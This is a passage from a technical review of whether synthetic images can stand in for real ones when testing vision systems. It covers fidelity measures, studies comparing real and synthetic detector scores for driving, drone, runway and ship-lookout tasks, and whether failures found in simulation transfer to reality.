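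Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility*, compared twelve measures, including FID, LPIPS and SSIM, over a wider range of subjects. Their 21 synthetic datasets fell into seven groups, including street scenes, aerial photographs, crops, metal parts and medical images. They studied synthetic images as training data, and asked whether systems do better on real images when the synthetic images they were trained on score as more similar to real ones.

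No measure was consistently the best. Over all 21 datasets, the correlation with the trained systems' results was 0.585 for LPIPS and 0.545 for LoFTR, which counts matching points in two images. Without the four datasets of metal parts, the correlations fell to 0.271 and 0.160. Measures of appearance tended to do better when the main differences were in texture, light or weather, and point matching did better when objects or viewpoints had moved.

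Bartkowiak and colleagues also combined one measure of each type into a single score, which had a correlation of 0.834 on the datasets used to fit it. When they fitted the score on some groups and tested it on the others, the typical correlation was still positive, but 19% of trials gave a negative one.

Images that are good for training can be bad for testing, so the audit doesn't show which measure testers should use. But it suggests that a measure that worked for rendered streets needs checking again before anyone relies on it for fog at sea.

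### Comparing internal features and outputs

FID and LPIPS use the features of a separate network, but the tester can instead use those of the system under test. Cheng and colleagues call a synthetic image faithful in its latent features if, at every layer the tester has chosen, its features are within a set distance of those for a real image of the same scenario. This shows whether the system processes the two images similarly. But many of the system's features hardly affect its output, and the comparison gives them as much weight as the few that determine it.

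Output fidelity skips the inside of the system. If f is the system, x_s the synthetic image and x_r a real image of the same scenario, the requirement is

D(f(x_s), f(x_r)) ≤ ε

where D is a measure of distance between outputs and ε is the largest difference the tester accepts. For a steering system, D could be the difference between two steering angles. For a detector, it could be one minus the IoU of two boxes.

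Cheng and colleagues prove that a system's outputs for a synthetic image and a real one differ by at most ε if the images differ by less than a certain limit. The limit must be small enough that no smaller change to the synthetic image can alter the output by more than ε. It can be tiny, because changes invisible to people can make a neural network give a different answer. A synthetic image that looks perfect to the tester may therefore still differ from the real one by more than the limit.

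Output fidelity requires the system to make the same mistakes on a real image and its synthetic copy. In an example from Steinhauser and colleagues, a detector mistakes a bush for a car in a real frame, so a valid synthetic copy must cause the same false positive. None of the kinds of modified image they tested met this strict standard, not even the mildly compressed photographs.

A detector probably can't be expected to give exactly the same output on real and synthetic images, since trivial changes can alter its output. Elmquist and colleagues simulated the same drive past small traffic cones several times, varying the camera's position by about a centimetre and its angle by about a degree. The accuracy of the detector's boxes still differed between simulations from frame to frame. The difference was smaller when they compared the distribution of results over groups of similar cones. A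 tester therefore needs to know how much the output varies between real images of the same scene before attributing a change to the generator. In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei and colleagues suggest using matched pairs of real images to set the acceptable difference, for example at the value that 95% of the pairs stay below.

### Safety-aware fidelity

Some differences in output don't matter for safety. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian 200 m from a slow-moving car. A generator may draw such a small figure badly, so that the detector finds the real pedestrian but misses the synthetic one. The image fails the test of output fidelity, but the car doesn't need to react to the pedestrian yet.

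Safety-aware fidelity ignores such differences. It starts with a description of the scene as a list of attributes, such as "near car: 1, far car: 1, rain: 1", where 1 means present. The tester rewrites the system's output in the same form and keeps only the attributes that matter for safety. A synthetic image is faithful if the resulting list matches the list for at least one real image that fits the description.

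Suppose only the near car matters for emergency braking:

| Detected in the real image | Detected in the synthetic image | Same output? | Same safety consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near car and far car | Near car only | No | Yes |
| Neither car | Neither car | Yes | Yes |
| Neither car | Near car only | No | No |

In the second row, the synthetic image reproduces a dangerous failure, which is what a tester wants. The third row shows the dangerous kind of mismatch, in which the system passes the synthetic test but fails in reality.

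Cheng and colleagues tried this with 90 KITTI photographs, three synthetic versions of each and three object detectors. They counted an inconsistency whenever a detector found a relevant car in one image of a pair but missed it in the other. They then tried 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness settings on the synthetic images. With one detector and one set of images, the worst combination gave 123 inconsistencies and the best gave 105. The best combination depended on the detector. It also sometimes changed when they counted all cars instead of only the relevant ones, so a generator tuned for overall agreement is not necessarily the best for safety.

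### Does a clean synthetic test guarantee safety?

Cheng and colleagues hope for more than agreement on single images. They write that an absence of safety-critical issues in synthetic tests "can provide a strong safety guarantee in real-world behavior". This would follow if the synthetic images reproduced every dangerous failure, but the paper's definition requires much less.

A synthetic image counts as faithful if it matches at least one real image. Suppose a tester has 100 photographs of a trawler 400 m away in 800 m visibility, and the lookout finds the trawler in only one. A rendered image in which the lookout finds the trawler still passes, because it matches that one photograph. A guarantee would require the synthetic result to reflect how often the lookout finds the trawler in real images that fit the description.

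The definition also requires a real counterpart for every synthetic image, but not a synthetic counterpart for every real situation. If the generator never produces a trawler half hidden by a breaking wave, all its images can be faithful and the lookout can still fail at sea. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is one-sided and say they chose this for simplicity.

The tester also has to know which objects matter. In their experiment, Cheng and colleagues treated small objects as too distant to be dangerous, which they call an oversimplification. This would be a bad rule for a ship lookout, because a size threshold would treat a small boat nearby and a large ship far away almost alike. In the example camera, a boat 10 m long and 2 m high at a distance of 1 km covers about 17 by 3 pixels, and a 200 m ship at 20 km covers about 17 by 2. A ship travelling at 15 knots would take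 about two minutes to reach the boat's position and 43 minutes to reach the large ship's.

A description that includes the right objects must also include everything else that affects the vehicle's reaction. Cheng and colleagues assume that the car will make the same decision whenever the safety-relevant attributes are the same. This assumption could fail if the vision system detects an object late, puts its bounding box slightly in the wrong place, or detects it in some frames of a sequence but not others.

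Finally, the agreement has to carry over to scenes without real photographs. Cheng and colleagues call this a crucial assumption and leave testing it to future work. They chose the best image settings on the same 90 photographs they used for the scores, so the agreement may be lower on new scenes. Even the best result above left more than one inconsistency per photograph on average. These experiments therefore don't show that any current generator provides the strong guarantee, which remains a goal for future ones.

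### Right answers for the wrong reason

A vision system can produce the same output for a real and a synthetic image, with the same safety consequences, while relying on different features in each. An automated lookout might report a real trawler because of its hull and a pasted-in one because of the hard edge around the cut-out. The test would count as a success, but it wouldn't show that the lookout can recognise the hull in fog.

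*Quantifying Fidelity* proposes decisive-feature fidelity, which compares the parts of a real and a synthetic image that a vision system's output depends on. Software searches for the smallest change to the real image that would shift the system's output, and the changed pixels form a map of those parts. The software does the same for the synthetic image, averages each map over the cells of a 16 by 16 grid, and calculates the mean squared difference between the averaged maps, which is zero when they are identical.

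For example, suppose the grid has only four cells. To shift a steering system's output, the software has to change only the road cell by 0.04 in the real image, and only the sky cell by 0.04 in the synthetic image. The distance is (0.04² + 0.04²) / 4 = 0.0008, even if the two steering angles are the same. If the software instead had to change only the road cell of the synthetic image, by 0.02, the distance would be 0.02² / 4 = 0.0001. The evidence would then be in the same place, but a smaller change would shift the output. The measure therefore combines differences in location and strength.

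The grid is coarse for objects on the horizon. In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame, each cell is 120 pixels wide and about 68 high. The ship at 15 km fills less than 1% of a cell, so the map could not show whether the lookout relied on the ship or on the water next to it.

Safaei and colleagues tested the measure on 2,126 image pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. They used three driving systems with fixed weights, which estimated the steering angle, the drivable area of the road and the lane lines. In one example, they adjusted an image generator to make the drivable-area outputs agree. The output error fell by 74%, but the distance between the evidence maps rose by 16%.

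They then adjusted the generator's settings to reduce the evidence distance as well. On images not used in this adjustment, the distance fell for all three systems, and the outputs also agreed better.

### Ten generators and three driving systems

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested the measure more strictly in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They trained ten versions of a diffusion model to produce images in the style of Virtual KITTI 2 from maps of the objects in each scene. One version learned only to reproduce the target images. Of the other nine, three were also trained to match the driving systems' outputs, three to match the evidence maps, and three to match the evidence by type of object, such as road or sky.

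They generated counterparts for 96 KITTI photographs and ran the same three kinds of driving system on them, again with fixed weights. To map the evidence, they used software that altered each image in 60 or 80 small steps to shift a summary of the system's output by 0.1, with penalties for large or ragged changes. From the versions that achieved at least 80% of this shift, the software selected the one that differed least from the original.

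If output agreement were a good sign of matching evidence, higher agreement would go with a smaller distance between the maps, and the rank correlation would be close to −1. The correlations were much weaker:

| Driving system | Mean output agreement (1 = identical) | Rank correlation, 96 pairs (95% interval) | Rank correlation, 60 pairs from other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | 0.32 | +0.22 (0.10 to 0.34) | −0.07 |
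| Drivable area | 0.45 | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | 0.12 | −0.09 (−0.19 to 0.02) | −0.02 |

For steering, better agreement even went with slightly larger differences in the evidence. Three of the ten generators, all trained to match the steering system, produced visibly bad images, but excluding them did not strengthen the connection. Visual similarity, measured by LPIPS, and the distance between the systems' internal features did little better as substitutes for the evidence distance. On the 96 pairs, neither had a correlation with it stronger than 0.22.

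Safaei and colleagues also counted cases in which the image and output matched relatively well but the evidence matched relatively badly. They found 426 in 2,880 comparisons, or 14.8%, which is only slightly more than the 13.5% expected if the two were unrelated. A relatively good match was also not necessarily a close one. The outputs did not agree closely on average, and the lane-line example chosen to illustrate a good match had an agreement of only 0.20. (The three agreement scales differ, so these figures can't be compared between systems.) Many of the 426 cases are therefore not, in the strict sense, right answers for the wrong reason.

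A weak correlation could also mean that the evidence maps are mostly noise. To check this, Safaei and colleagues put evidence in a known location. They added a small patch to the top left of road images and retrained two copies of the steering system. For one copy, only the patch's brightness indicated the correct steering angle. For the other, the patch was uninformative, so the copy still had to use the road.

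They then tested both copies on 60 new frames, setting the patch's brightness to match the original system's answer. Both copies had an agreement score of 0.66 with the original, so comparing their outputs did not distinguish them, but their evidence maps differed. The copy that relied on the patch had 3.5 times as much of its map on the patch as chance would predict, while the copy that used the road had 0.7 times as much. The first copy's evidence distance from the original system was 2.1 times the second's.

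This is good evidence that the measure can detect a wrong reason, at least for steering. However, the patch was easier to distinguish because it was in a part of the frame where the road rarely appears, and a similar test did not work for the other two systems. The experiment also compared different systems on the same images, whereas a tester needs to compare one system on real and synthetic images. An earlier attempt to plant a misleading cue in the synthetic images produced no clear response, which Safaei and colleagues attribute to the simplified method they used to plant it.

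The results also depend on the method used to find the evidence. Safaei and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with a second method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The correlation between the two methods' evidence distances was 0.87 for the drivable area, but 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. A tester who switched methods for steering or lane lines would get a largely different list of suspicious images.

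The attempt to improve the generators failed, as none of the nine specially trained versions had a significantly smaller evidence distance than the basic one for any of the three systems. This contradicts the success reported in *Quantifying Fidelity*, but that experiment adjusted a few settings of an existing generator and used more images. The later one retrained much larger parts of the generator and tested it on 96 pairs. Safaei and colleagues can't tell which of these differences explains the conflicting results. With so few pairs, they also can't rule out a small improvement.

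They recommend using the measure to pick out images with a large distance, which an engineer can then look at more closely. A small distance doesn't show that the synthetic test is safe to rely on. Screening takes about a second per image for each system.

### Rare scenes have no real counterpart

Nearly all of these measures compare synthetic images with real ones. Measures of pixels, features, outputs, safety consequences and evidence usually need a real image of the same scene. FID doesn't need pairs, but it needs many real images of the same conditions. Rare scenes usually have neither a matching real image nor a large set of similar ones.

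Elmquist and colleagues relax the requirement for pairs by matching individual objects rather than whole images. They look for real and simulated objects in similar surroundings, judged by the position and size of the labelled boxes, and compare how accurately the detector finds them. This allows the use of ordinary recordings, but objects without a similar real counterpart are left out. When they compared cones in a real laboratory with cones in a simulated corridor, fewer than 20% of the green ones had a match, and complicated arrangements were the least likely to have one.

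Decisive-feature fidelity is also harder to interpret when the hazard is invented. In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei and colleagues say that it works best when the simulation recreates a real scene. If a tester adds a ship that was not in the original photograph, the evidence the lookout uses should change, so a large distance from the photograph may be correct. For invented hazards, they suggest checking whether the evidence stays consistent as the tester changes the synthetic scene in small steps. This check can reveal erratic behaviour, but it could miss a lookout that relies on the same rendering artefact at every step.

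A tester could also measure fidelity in conditions where real images are available and assume the same fidelity in rarer ones. For fog, this would mean comparing real and rendered images of ships at 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 m visibility before relying on renderings at 300 m. But in Feng and colleagues' rendered haze, the collapse came only below 800 m, so good agreement at 1,000 m would not show whether the collapse happens at the same visibility in real fog.

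## Do scores on synthetic images match scores on real ones?

Fidelity measures compare individual images, or a system's responses to them, but developers usually judge a system by its score on a whole test set. Synthetic and real scores can agree in four ways, and each supports a different decision.

| Kind of agreement | What has to match | What a tester could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | The score in each condition | Estimate how well a lookout works in real fog |
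| Same effect of a condition | The change in score from clear air to fog | Find the conditions that cause trouble |
| Same ranking of systems | The order of the scores | Choose the better of two lookouts |
| Same errors | The ships that the lookout misses in each image | Look for the cause of a particular miss |

Suppose lookout A has an AP of 0.80 in clear air and 0.50 in fog on real images, and 0.70 and 0.40 on synthetic ones. The synthetic scores are too low, but the drop of 0.30 is correct. Lookout B scores 0.75 and 0.55 on real images, and 0.55 and 0.35 on synthetic ones, so its drop of 0.20 is also correct. But B scores higher than A in real fog and lower in synthetic fog, because the synthetic images lower B's scores by 0.20 and A's by only 0.10. A synthetic test can therefore give the right effect of fog on both systems and still rank the worse one higher in fog.

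A system can also score equally on real and synthetic images while making different errors. For example, a ship detector may miss ten ships in each set, but different ones. Checking for this requires paired images, where each synthetic image recreates a real one. The other comparisons need only two sets that show the same conditions.

### Early evidence from driving

Virtual KITTI, released in 2016, recreates five of the KITTI street recordings in a game engine. Its makers ran tracking software, which follows each vehicle from frame to frame, on both the real and synthetic versions. According to Fokkinga and colleagues, trackers trained on real data behaved similarly on both. The differences remained small when the test was repeated with a more realistic version from 2020.

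SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset from 2022 with 2.5 million labelled frames, does not copy particular recordings, so its paper compares trends in detector scores with those on BDD100K, a large collection of real driving images. Changes in conditions such as weather and time of day lowered scores in similar ways on both datasets. However, the detectors did best under overcast skies in the real images and in clear weather in the simulated ones. The simulation may have made the glare and hard shadows of real sunshine too mild.

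In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) compared scores image by image. They took the label maps of 500 Cityscapes photographs, which mark every pixel as road, person, car and so on, and used a GAN-based video generator to create a new street scene from each map. Each synthetic image therefore had the same objects in the same places as its photograph, and the same ground truth. They ran one segmentation network on both sets of images.

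The correlation between real and synthetic scores was about 0.7 for cars and for people. For the average over all classes in an image it was only 0.40, so the real scores account for about 16% of the variation in the synthetic ones. It rose to 0.46 with 15,000 further video frames, which suited the generator better but were labelled by a stronger network related to the one under test, not by people. The correlation for sky was low although the network recognised sky well, probably because nearly every image scored high, leaving little variation to compare.

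A high correlation would not mean that the scores were equal, because correlation ignores a constant gap between them. The network's errors also differed between real and synthetic images. Rosenzweig and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the network's output whether the input was real or synthetic, using properties such as the size of each labelled area and the network's uncertainty at its edges. The classifier was usually right, and it was more accurate when given only the network's errors.

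Rosenzweig and colleagues wanted to test scenes for which no photograph exists, so they used the same generator to turn label maps from a driving simulator into images. They argue that simulated and real label maps differ less than simulated and real images do, so results from the paired test should carry over. On 100 simulated videos, the network's mIoU was 0.196, about 0.07 lower than on the images generated from real label maps. Either harder scenes or poorer images could explain the drop. In one image, the generator produced something on the right that looked almost like a stop sign.

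### Five streets and their virtual copies

In 2024, Fokkinga and colleagues ran two newer detectors, a smaller and a larger version of YOLOv8, on the five KITTI recordings and the 2020 copies. The table gives their simplified AP, averaged over the frames of each recording.

| Recording | Smaller detector, real | Smaller detector, virtual | Larger detector, real | Larger detector, virtual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
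| Crowded urban street | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Urban road and busy junction | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Busy junction, camera mostly still | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Forest road | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Motorway | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

For both detectors, the easiest and hardest recordings are also the easiest and hardest among the virtual copies. The junction filmed with a stationary camera is the second hardest in reality but the second easiest in the copies. The larger detector scores higher than the smaller one on every recording and every copy.

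On the urban road, the larger detector scored 0.50 in both versions but produced 1,099 false positives in the real frames and 524 in the virtual ones. Part of the difference arises because the people who labelled KITTI left out many partly hidden cars that the game engine labels. Detecting one of these cars therefore counts as a false positive only in the real frames.

On the crowded street, where this problem is greatest, the larger detector's counts give a precision of 46% and a recall of 88% on real frames, compared with 80% and 68% on virtual ones. The same detector therefore looks prone to false detections in the real test and to missed cars in the virtual one. A tester could reduce the difference by labelling both versions under one rule, such as counting only cars that are at least half visible.

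Real and virtual scores can differ even when both versions have the same number of labelled vehicles. The forest road has 1,413 in each, but the larger detector had 1,022 false positives on the real frames and 267 on the virtual ones. Fokkinga and colleagues found that the virtual copy lacks many objects from the real recording. In one frame, at least five cars are visible in the photograph and only three in the copy. The detector can find the other cars only in the real frame, where those detections count as false positives.

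For the larger detector on the forest road, the scores of 0.86 and 0.88 are not significantly different when a test compares only the two averages, but they clearly are when it compares each frame with its copy, because pairing removes the variation between easy and hard frames. Even a significant difference of 0.02 may be too small to matter, so the tester has to decide before the test how large a difference is acceptable.

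### A junction by day, at night and in rain

The KITTI recordings contain little bad weather, so Fokkinga and colleagues used the junction in Eindhoven to compare the effects of darkness and rain. They took 60 labelled frames from each of four 15-minute real videos, one per condition, and generated 1,000 simulated frames per condition. Only street lamps and headlights lit the simulated scene at night, and for rain they changed how the ground reflects light.

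| Condition | Smaller detector, real | Smaller detector, simulated | Larger detector, real | Larger detector, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Night, dry | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Day, rain | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Night, rain | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Darkness alone lowered the smaller detector's score by 0.03 on real frames and 0.19 on simulated ones, so the simulation exaggerated its effect. Adding rain at night lowered the real score by another 0.11 but raised the simulated score by 0.02. The larger detector shows the same pattern. A developer who relied on the simulation would collect more night images for training and ignore rain, though rainy nights appear to be the problem on real frames.

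The two errors nearly cancel out. From a dry day to a rainy night, the smaller detector's score fell by 0.14 on real frames and 0.17 on simulated ones, and the larger detector's fell by 0.18 and 0.14. A tester who compared only these two conditions would conclude that the simulation works well. The larger detector's scores on a rainy night, 0.61 and 0.59, are the closest match in the table, even though the simulation reproduced neither step correctly. Someone testing simulated fog at night for a ship lookout should therefore check fog and darkness separately as well as together.

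The real scores are also an imperfect reference, because traffic in the real videos thinned out as it got dark. The 60 daytime frames contain 461 labelled vehicles (7.7 per frame) and the 60 dry night frames contain 201 (3.4 per frame), while the simulation has about 6 per frame in every condition. Sparse traffic is probably easier because fewer cars hide each other. Darkness may therefore have a larger real effect than 0.03, and the simulation may be less wrong about it than it seems.

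The data on rain at night are also limited, with only one video of a dry night and one of a rainy night. The larger detector missed 22% of the real vehicles on the dry night and 35% on the rainy one, but something else about the rainy night could have caused the difference. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if every vehicle were an independent observation, because the standard error of this 13-point difference would be about 4 points. However, the same vehicles often appear in more than one frame of a video, so the observations are not independent.

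Fokkinga and colleagues report that the real and simulated scores differ significantly in every condition, even where they are 0.61 and 0.59. With only 60 real frames, a difference that small would be significant only if scores hardly varied from frame to frame, so that result looks doubtful. The larger differences are more convincing, and trucks account for part of them. The simulation has one truck for every eight cars, and the detectors often missed the simulated trucks or reported them as cars. Because the score gives each vehicle class equal weight, errors on a few trucks have a large effect. On cars alone the scores were closer, though most still differed significantly.

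Such comparisons would be much cheaper without labels. Fokkinga and colleagues tried this with 1,000 real frames per condition, comparing how the detectors' confidence changes with the height of a box in the frame, which indicates the distance to the vehicle. For the larger detector by day, a fitted curve explained 27% of the variation in confidence on real frames but only 4% on simulated ones. This shows that the simulation differs from reality, but it doesn't show how far off the simulation's AP is. Fokkinga and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found a way to validate a simulation without real data.

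### Choosing a system to find road debris

Zhi and colleagues asked whether synthetic drone images lead to the same choice of system as real ones. For their road-debris test, they took frames from drone videos of city roads, recorded at heights of 30 to 80 m. They gave each frame to Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that can edit pictures, with written instructions specifying the debris, its appearance and its position.

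A multimodal model, which processes both images and text, then rejected pictures with severe blur, implausible or exaggerated debris, or obvious artefacts. A person reviewed the remaining pictures one by one. An annotator drew the boxes by hand, and a second person checked them. This procedure avoids mismatches between edits and automatic labels, but it loses much of the labour saving.

The final set has 200 synthetic images with 1,101 pieces of debris, and the real set has 76 images with 417 pieces, so both have about 5.5 per image. The synthetic images are not paired with the real ones. Zhi and colleagues ran four systems that search for objects described in words, and kept each system's settings the same for both sets.

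| System | F1, real | F1, synthetic | False positives per image, real | False positives per image, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

All four scores are lower on the synthetic images, but the order is the same. To find out how much the results depend on the choice of images, Zhi and colleagues drew random sets of images from each collection 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the scores. Gemini came first every time on both real and synthetic images, and its lead over each of the others was clear. The order of the other three remained uncertain. When they drew only 76 synthetic images, to match the size of the real set, Gemini still always came first, but the full order matched the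 order on the real images in only 71% of draws.

The systems found about as much debris in the synthetic images as in the real ones, and most of the drop in F1 comes from false positives. Rex-Omni found 2.25 pieces per real image and 2.37 per synthetic image, but it produced five times as many false positives on the synthetic images. If its false-positive rate had stayed the same as on real images, its synthetic F1 would have been about 0.48, slightly higher than its F1 on real images. The generator may have added small, unlabelled details that resemble debris, though Zhi and colleagues did not establish the cause. The synthetic test still picks the right system, but it would greatly overstate how many false alarms a developer should expect on real images.

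Screening by a multimodal model might also affect the ranking. The model tends to keep pictures in which it can recognise the debris, which could favour systems of the same kind. Gemini and Qwen3-VL, both general multimodal models, took the first two places on both the synthetic and the real images, so any such advantage did not change the winner here.

### Why the ranking changed for traffic

In their second comparison, Zhi and colleagues tested four detectors trained to find road users in drone images. The real set was the 1,610 test images of VisDrone, a public collection of such images. The synthetic set had 446 images from a different generator, made for five commercial uses: fires, illegal fishing, illegal parking, water rescue and street vending. They scored the detectors on eight classes, including pedestrians, cars and bicycles. No labelled object from any of these classes appeared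 in 106 of the synthetic images.

| Detector | AP, real | AP, synthetic | Rank, real | Rank, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5% | 26.4% | 1 | 4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.1% | 39.1% | 2 | 1 |
| YOLO11m | 19.0% | 31.4% | 3 | 2 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.3% | 31.2% | 4 | 3 |

Among the four detectors, scores on synthetic images reverse the real-image order of three of the six pairs, all involving Faster R-CNN. These reversals compare single scores without a margin of error, and Zhi and colleagues did not repeat the random draws for this case. The real scores span only 2.2 percentage points, so another sample of real images might have put a different detector first.

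Two systems swap ranks on synthetic images when the change in scores favours the weaker system by more than the stronger one's lead on real images. Faster R-CNN leads RF-DETR by 1.3 points on real images, but its score is 5.9 points higher on synthetic images and RF-DETR's is 20.0 points higher. The 14.1-point difference between those gains puts RF-DETR ahead. In the debris test, Gemini leads Qwen3-VL by 0.200 on real images. Gemini's score is 0.075 lower on synthetic images and Qwen3-VL's is 0.099 lower, so Gemini's lead grows slightly.

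This also means that reversals are most likely where they do the least harm. A developer who chose RF-DETR because of the synthetic test would end up 1.3 points below the best choice on VisDrone. The mistake would be more serious if the developer paid extra for RF-DETR, or gave up a faster detector for it, because of its advantage of nearly 13 points on the synthetic test.

The synthetic images of fires, fishing spots and parked cars also show different situations from those in VisDrone, so some of the reversals might also occur between two sets of real photographs. To separate the effect of the situations from that of using synthetic images, a tester would need real and synthetic images of the same situations.

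Zhi and colleagues compared the content of the synthetic images with that of 194 real images of the same five commercial uses, but did not run the detectors on the real images. For each use, they found the size, as a share of the image, below which a quarter of the real objects' bounding boxes fall. If the synthetic objects had the same sizes, a quarter of their boxes would also fall below it, but only 0.78% did for illegal fishing, 1.05% for illegal parking and 0.35% for water rescue. The mix of objects also differed. Pedestrians appear in 81% of the real illegal-parking images and in none of the synthetic ones.

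A shortage of small objects in a test set can raise a detector's score even if every picture looks perfect. A detector that finds 40% of small objects and 80% of the others would have a recall of 70% if a quarter of the objects were small, and almost 80% if only 1% were. Such a shortage would fit the higher scores on the synthetic set, but Zhi and colleagues don't claim that object size caused them, since the detectors' real scores come from VisDrone, not from these 194 images.

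A tester could correct for size by calculating recall separately for small and large objects, then weighting the two results by the proportions found in real images. But if only 0.35% of boxes are small, a set of 1,000 contains three or four small ones, far too few to measure recall reliably. A test of a ship lookout would therefore need a generator that produces enough distant ships.

Synthetic images were harder than real ones in the debris test and easier in the traffic test, so no general correction can work. In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) asked multimodal models which objects appear in both of two pictures. The models generally did worse on rendered pictures than on photographs, and the difference was smaller for models that did poorly overall. This pattern brings the scores of good and bad systems closer together and makes their ranking less certain. However,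 the rendered pictures were not paired with matching photographs, and they included oddities such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control.

### Runways from several generators

A camera system that helps an aircraft land has to find the runway from several kilometres away. For *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) used Google Earth Studio, which renders views of the ground from satellite images, to make 14,433 training images and 2,221 test images of other airports. They also hand-labelled 103 frames from videos of real landings. Later releases of the dataset contain more than 1,800 real images.

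One detector designed for runways has an AP of 0.760 on LARD's synthetic test images, 0.611 on ordinary real ones and 0.413 on difficult real ones. The synthetic score would therefore greatly overstate its performance on real images. But LARD's training images are all synthetic, which gives a detector trained on them an advantage on synthetic test images. A detector trained on photographs could show the opposite gap, as the ship detector of Raza and colleagues did. A gap measured with one detector may be useless for judging another trained on different data.

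In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) rendered the same aircraft positions with five generators. Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps and ArcGIS use satellite images, while X-Plane and Flight Simulator are flight simulators. About 110,000 images remained after faulty ones were removed. The researchers trained one detector on each source and tested it on all five, using different airports from those in the training images. The detector trained on X-Plane performed well on X-Plane images but poorly on the other four sources. The detector trained on Google Earth Studio, which combines satellite images with 3D buildings, generalized best to the other sources.

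These tests include no real photographs, so they can't show which generator is closest to reality. But a tester could use several generators to expose an error. Suppose a runway detector scores 0.90 on images from one generator and 0.60 on images of the same positions from another. Whatever it would score on real photographs, at least one of those scores must be off by 0.15 or more. Similar scores would be weaker evidence that both are right, because generators can share a fault. All the images in *LARD 2.0*, for example, show good weather.

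Comparisons like this also need labels that fit each generator. The same coordinates can appear in slightly different places from one generator to another, and an error of a few metres at a runway corner makes a label unusable. Bougacha and colleagues therefore measured the corners separately for each source.

The choice of which objects to label can by itself reverse the ranking of two detectors. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways that their rules allowed the aircraft to land on from its current position, and another on these plus borderline cases. When only the permitted runways counted as ground truth, the first detector had an mAP of 0.697 and the second 0.627. When the borderline runways also counted, the first scored 0.650 and the second 0.694, although the images and the detectors' boxes had not changed. If people label the real images by one rule and a program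 labels the synthetic ones by another, a reversal may have nothing to do with how the images look.

Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, trained detectors on a few real images and many from a flight simulator, then tested them on night images, which the real data lacked. This lack of real images is the usual difficulty with rare conditions. A tester can calculate a score on synthetic images of night landings, but needs real night images to check it.

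### Measuring the gap on a reconstruction

Neural reconstructions, made with a NeRF or Gaussian splatting, could make paired tests much less work. The software can re-render a recorded drive from the same camera positions, which gives every real frame a matching synthetic frame without modelling by hand. The tester then runs the same vision system on both sets of frames and subtracts one score from the other.

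The match will look better than it is if the comparison uses the same frames the software used to build the reconstruction, because the software adjusted the scene to fit them. The tester should keep some frames, such as every tenth one, out of the reconstruction and compare only those. A second recording of the same route shows how much the score varies between two real drives. If the AP is 0.70 on one drive and 0.67 on the other, a gap of 0.02 between a drive and its reconstruction is small enough to ignore.

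Held-back frames come from the recorded path, but a tester usually wants to move the camera or another car. To measure the gap away from that path, the tester could record the street again from the next lane and compare those frames with the reconstruction's views from the same positions. At sea, the tester could use a second camera some metres away on the same ship, which would record the same waves.

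### Which kinds of agreement held?

| Comparison | Equal scores | Same effect of conditions | Same ranking | Same errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes and repainted scenes | Not the aim | Moderate correlation between images | One system only | No |
| KITTI and its virtual copy | In some recordings | Easiest and hardest recording only | Yes | No |
| Junction in Eindhoven | Only on the rainy night, for one detector | No, for darkness and for rain at night | Yes | Not paired |
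| Road debris | No, synthetic lower | Not tested | Yes, certain only for the winner | Not paired, many more false positives |
| Traffic from drones | No, synthetic higher | Not tested | No, by point estimates | Not paired |

Synthetic images matched real ones most often on the ranking of systems, but mainly in easy cases. One compared a larger YOLOv8 with a smaller, less powerful version, and in another, the debris test, Gemini led by 0.20. When the real scores were within about two points of each other, the ranking changed. The scores themselves matched most closely when the synthetic images copied a particular street, but even then the labels and missing objects caused large differences in the errors. Rain by day hardly changed the scores on either real or synthetic images, but the synthetic images gave the wrong effect for darkness and for rain at night, the conditions a tester would most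 need to simulate.

A few dozen real images can be enough to check which of two systems is better if the gap between them is large. With 76 real images, Zhi and colleagues could confirm Gemini's lead of 0.20 over Qwen3-VL, but not Qwen3-VL's lead of 0.024 over LocateAnything. Checking how fog affects a lookout takes more real images, because the tester needs some with fog and some without, showing similar ships at similar distances.

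## Do failures found in artificial scenes occur in the real world?

Failure transfer means that a failure found in a synthetic scene also occurs in the matching real scene. For example, if an automated lookout misses a rendered trawler in fog, the tester wants to know whether it would also miss a real trawler in the same fog. Similar average scores on synthetic and real images don't show that failures transfer.

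A wrong result on a synthetic test is either a false alarm, where the lookout fails the test but would succeed at sea, or a hidden failure, where it passes but would fail at sea. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of simulated driving tests in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They warn that false alarms lead engineers to spend time on faults in the simulator, while a simulation milder than reality creates false confidence. Only 61 of the studies combine different kinds of measurement, such as sensor accuracy and safety outcomes.

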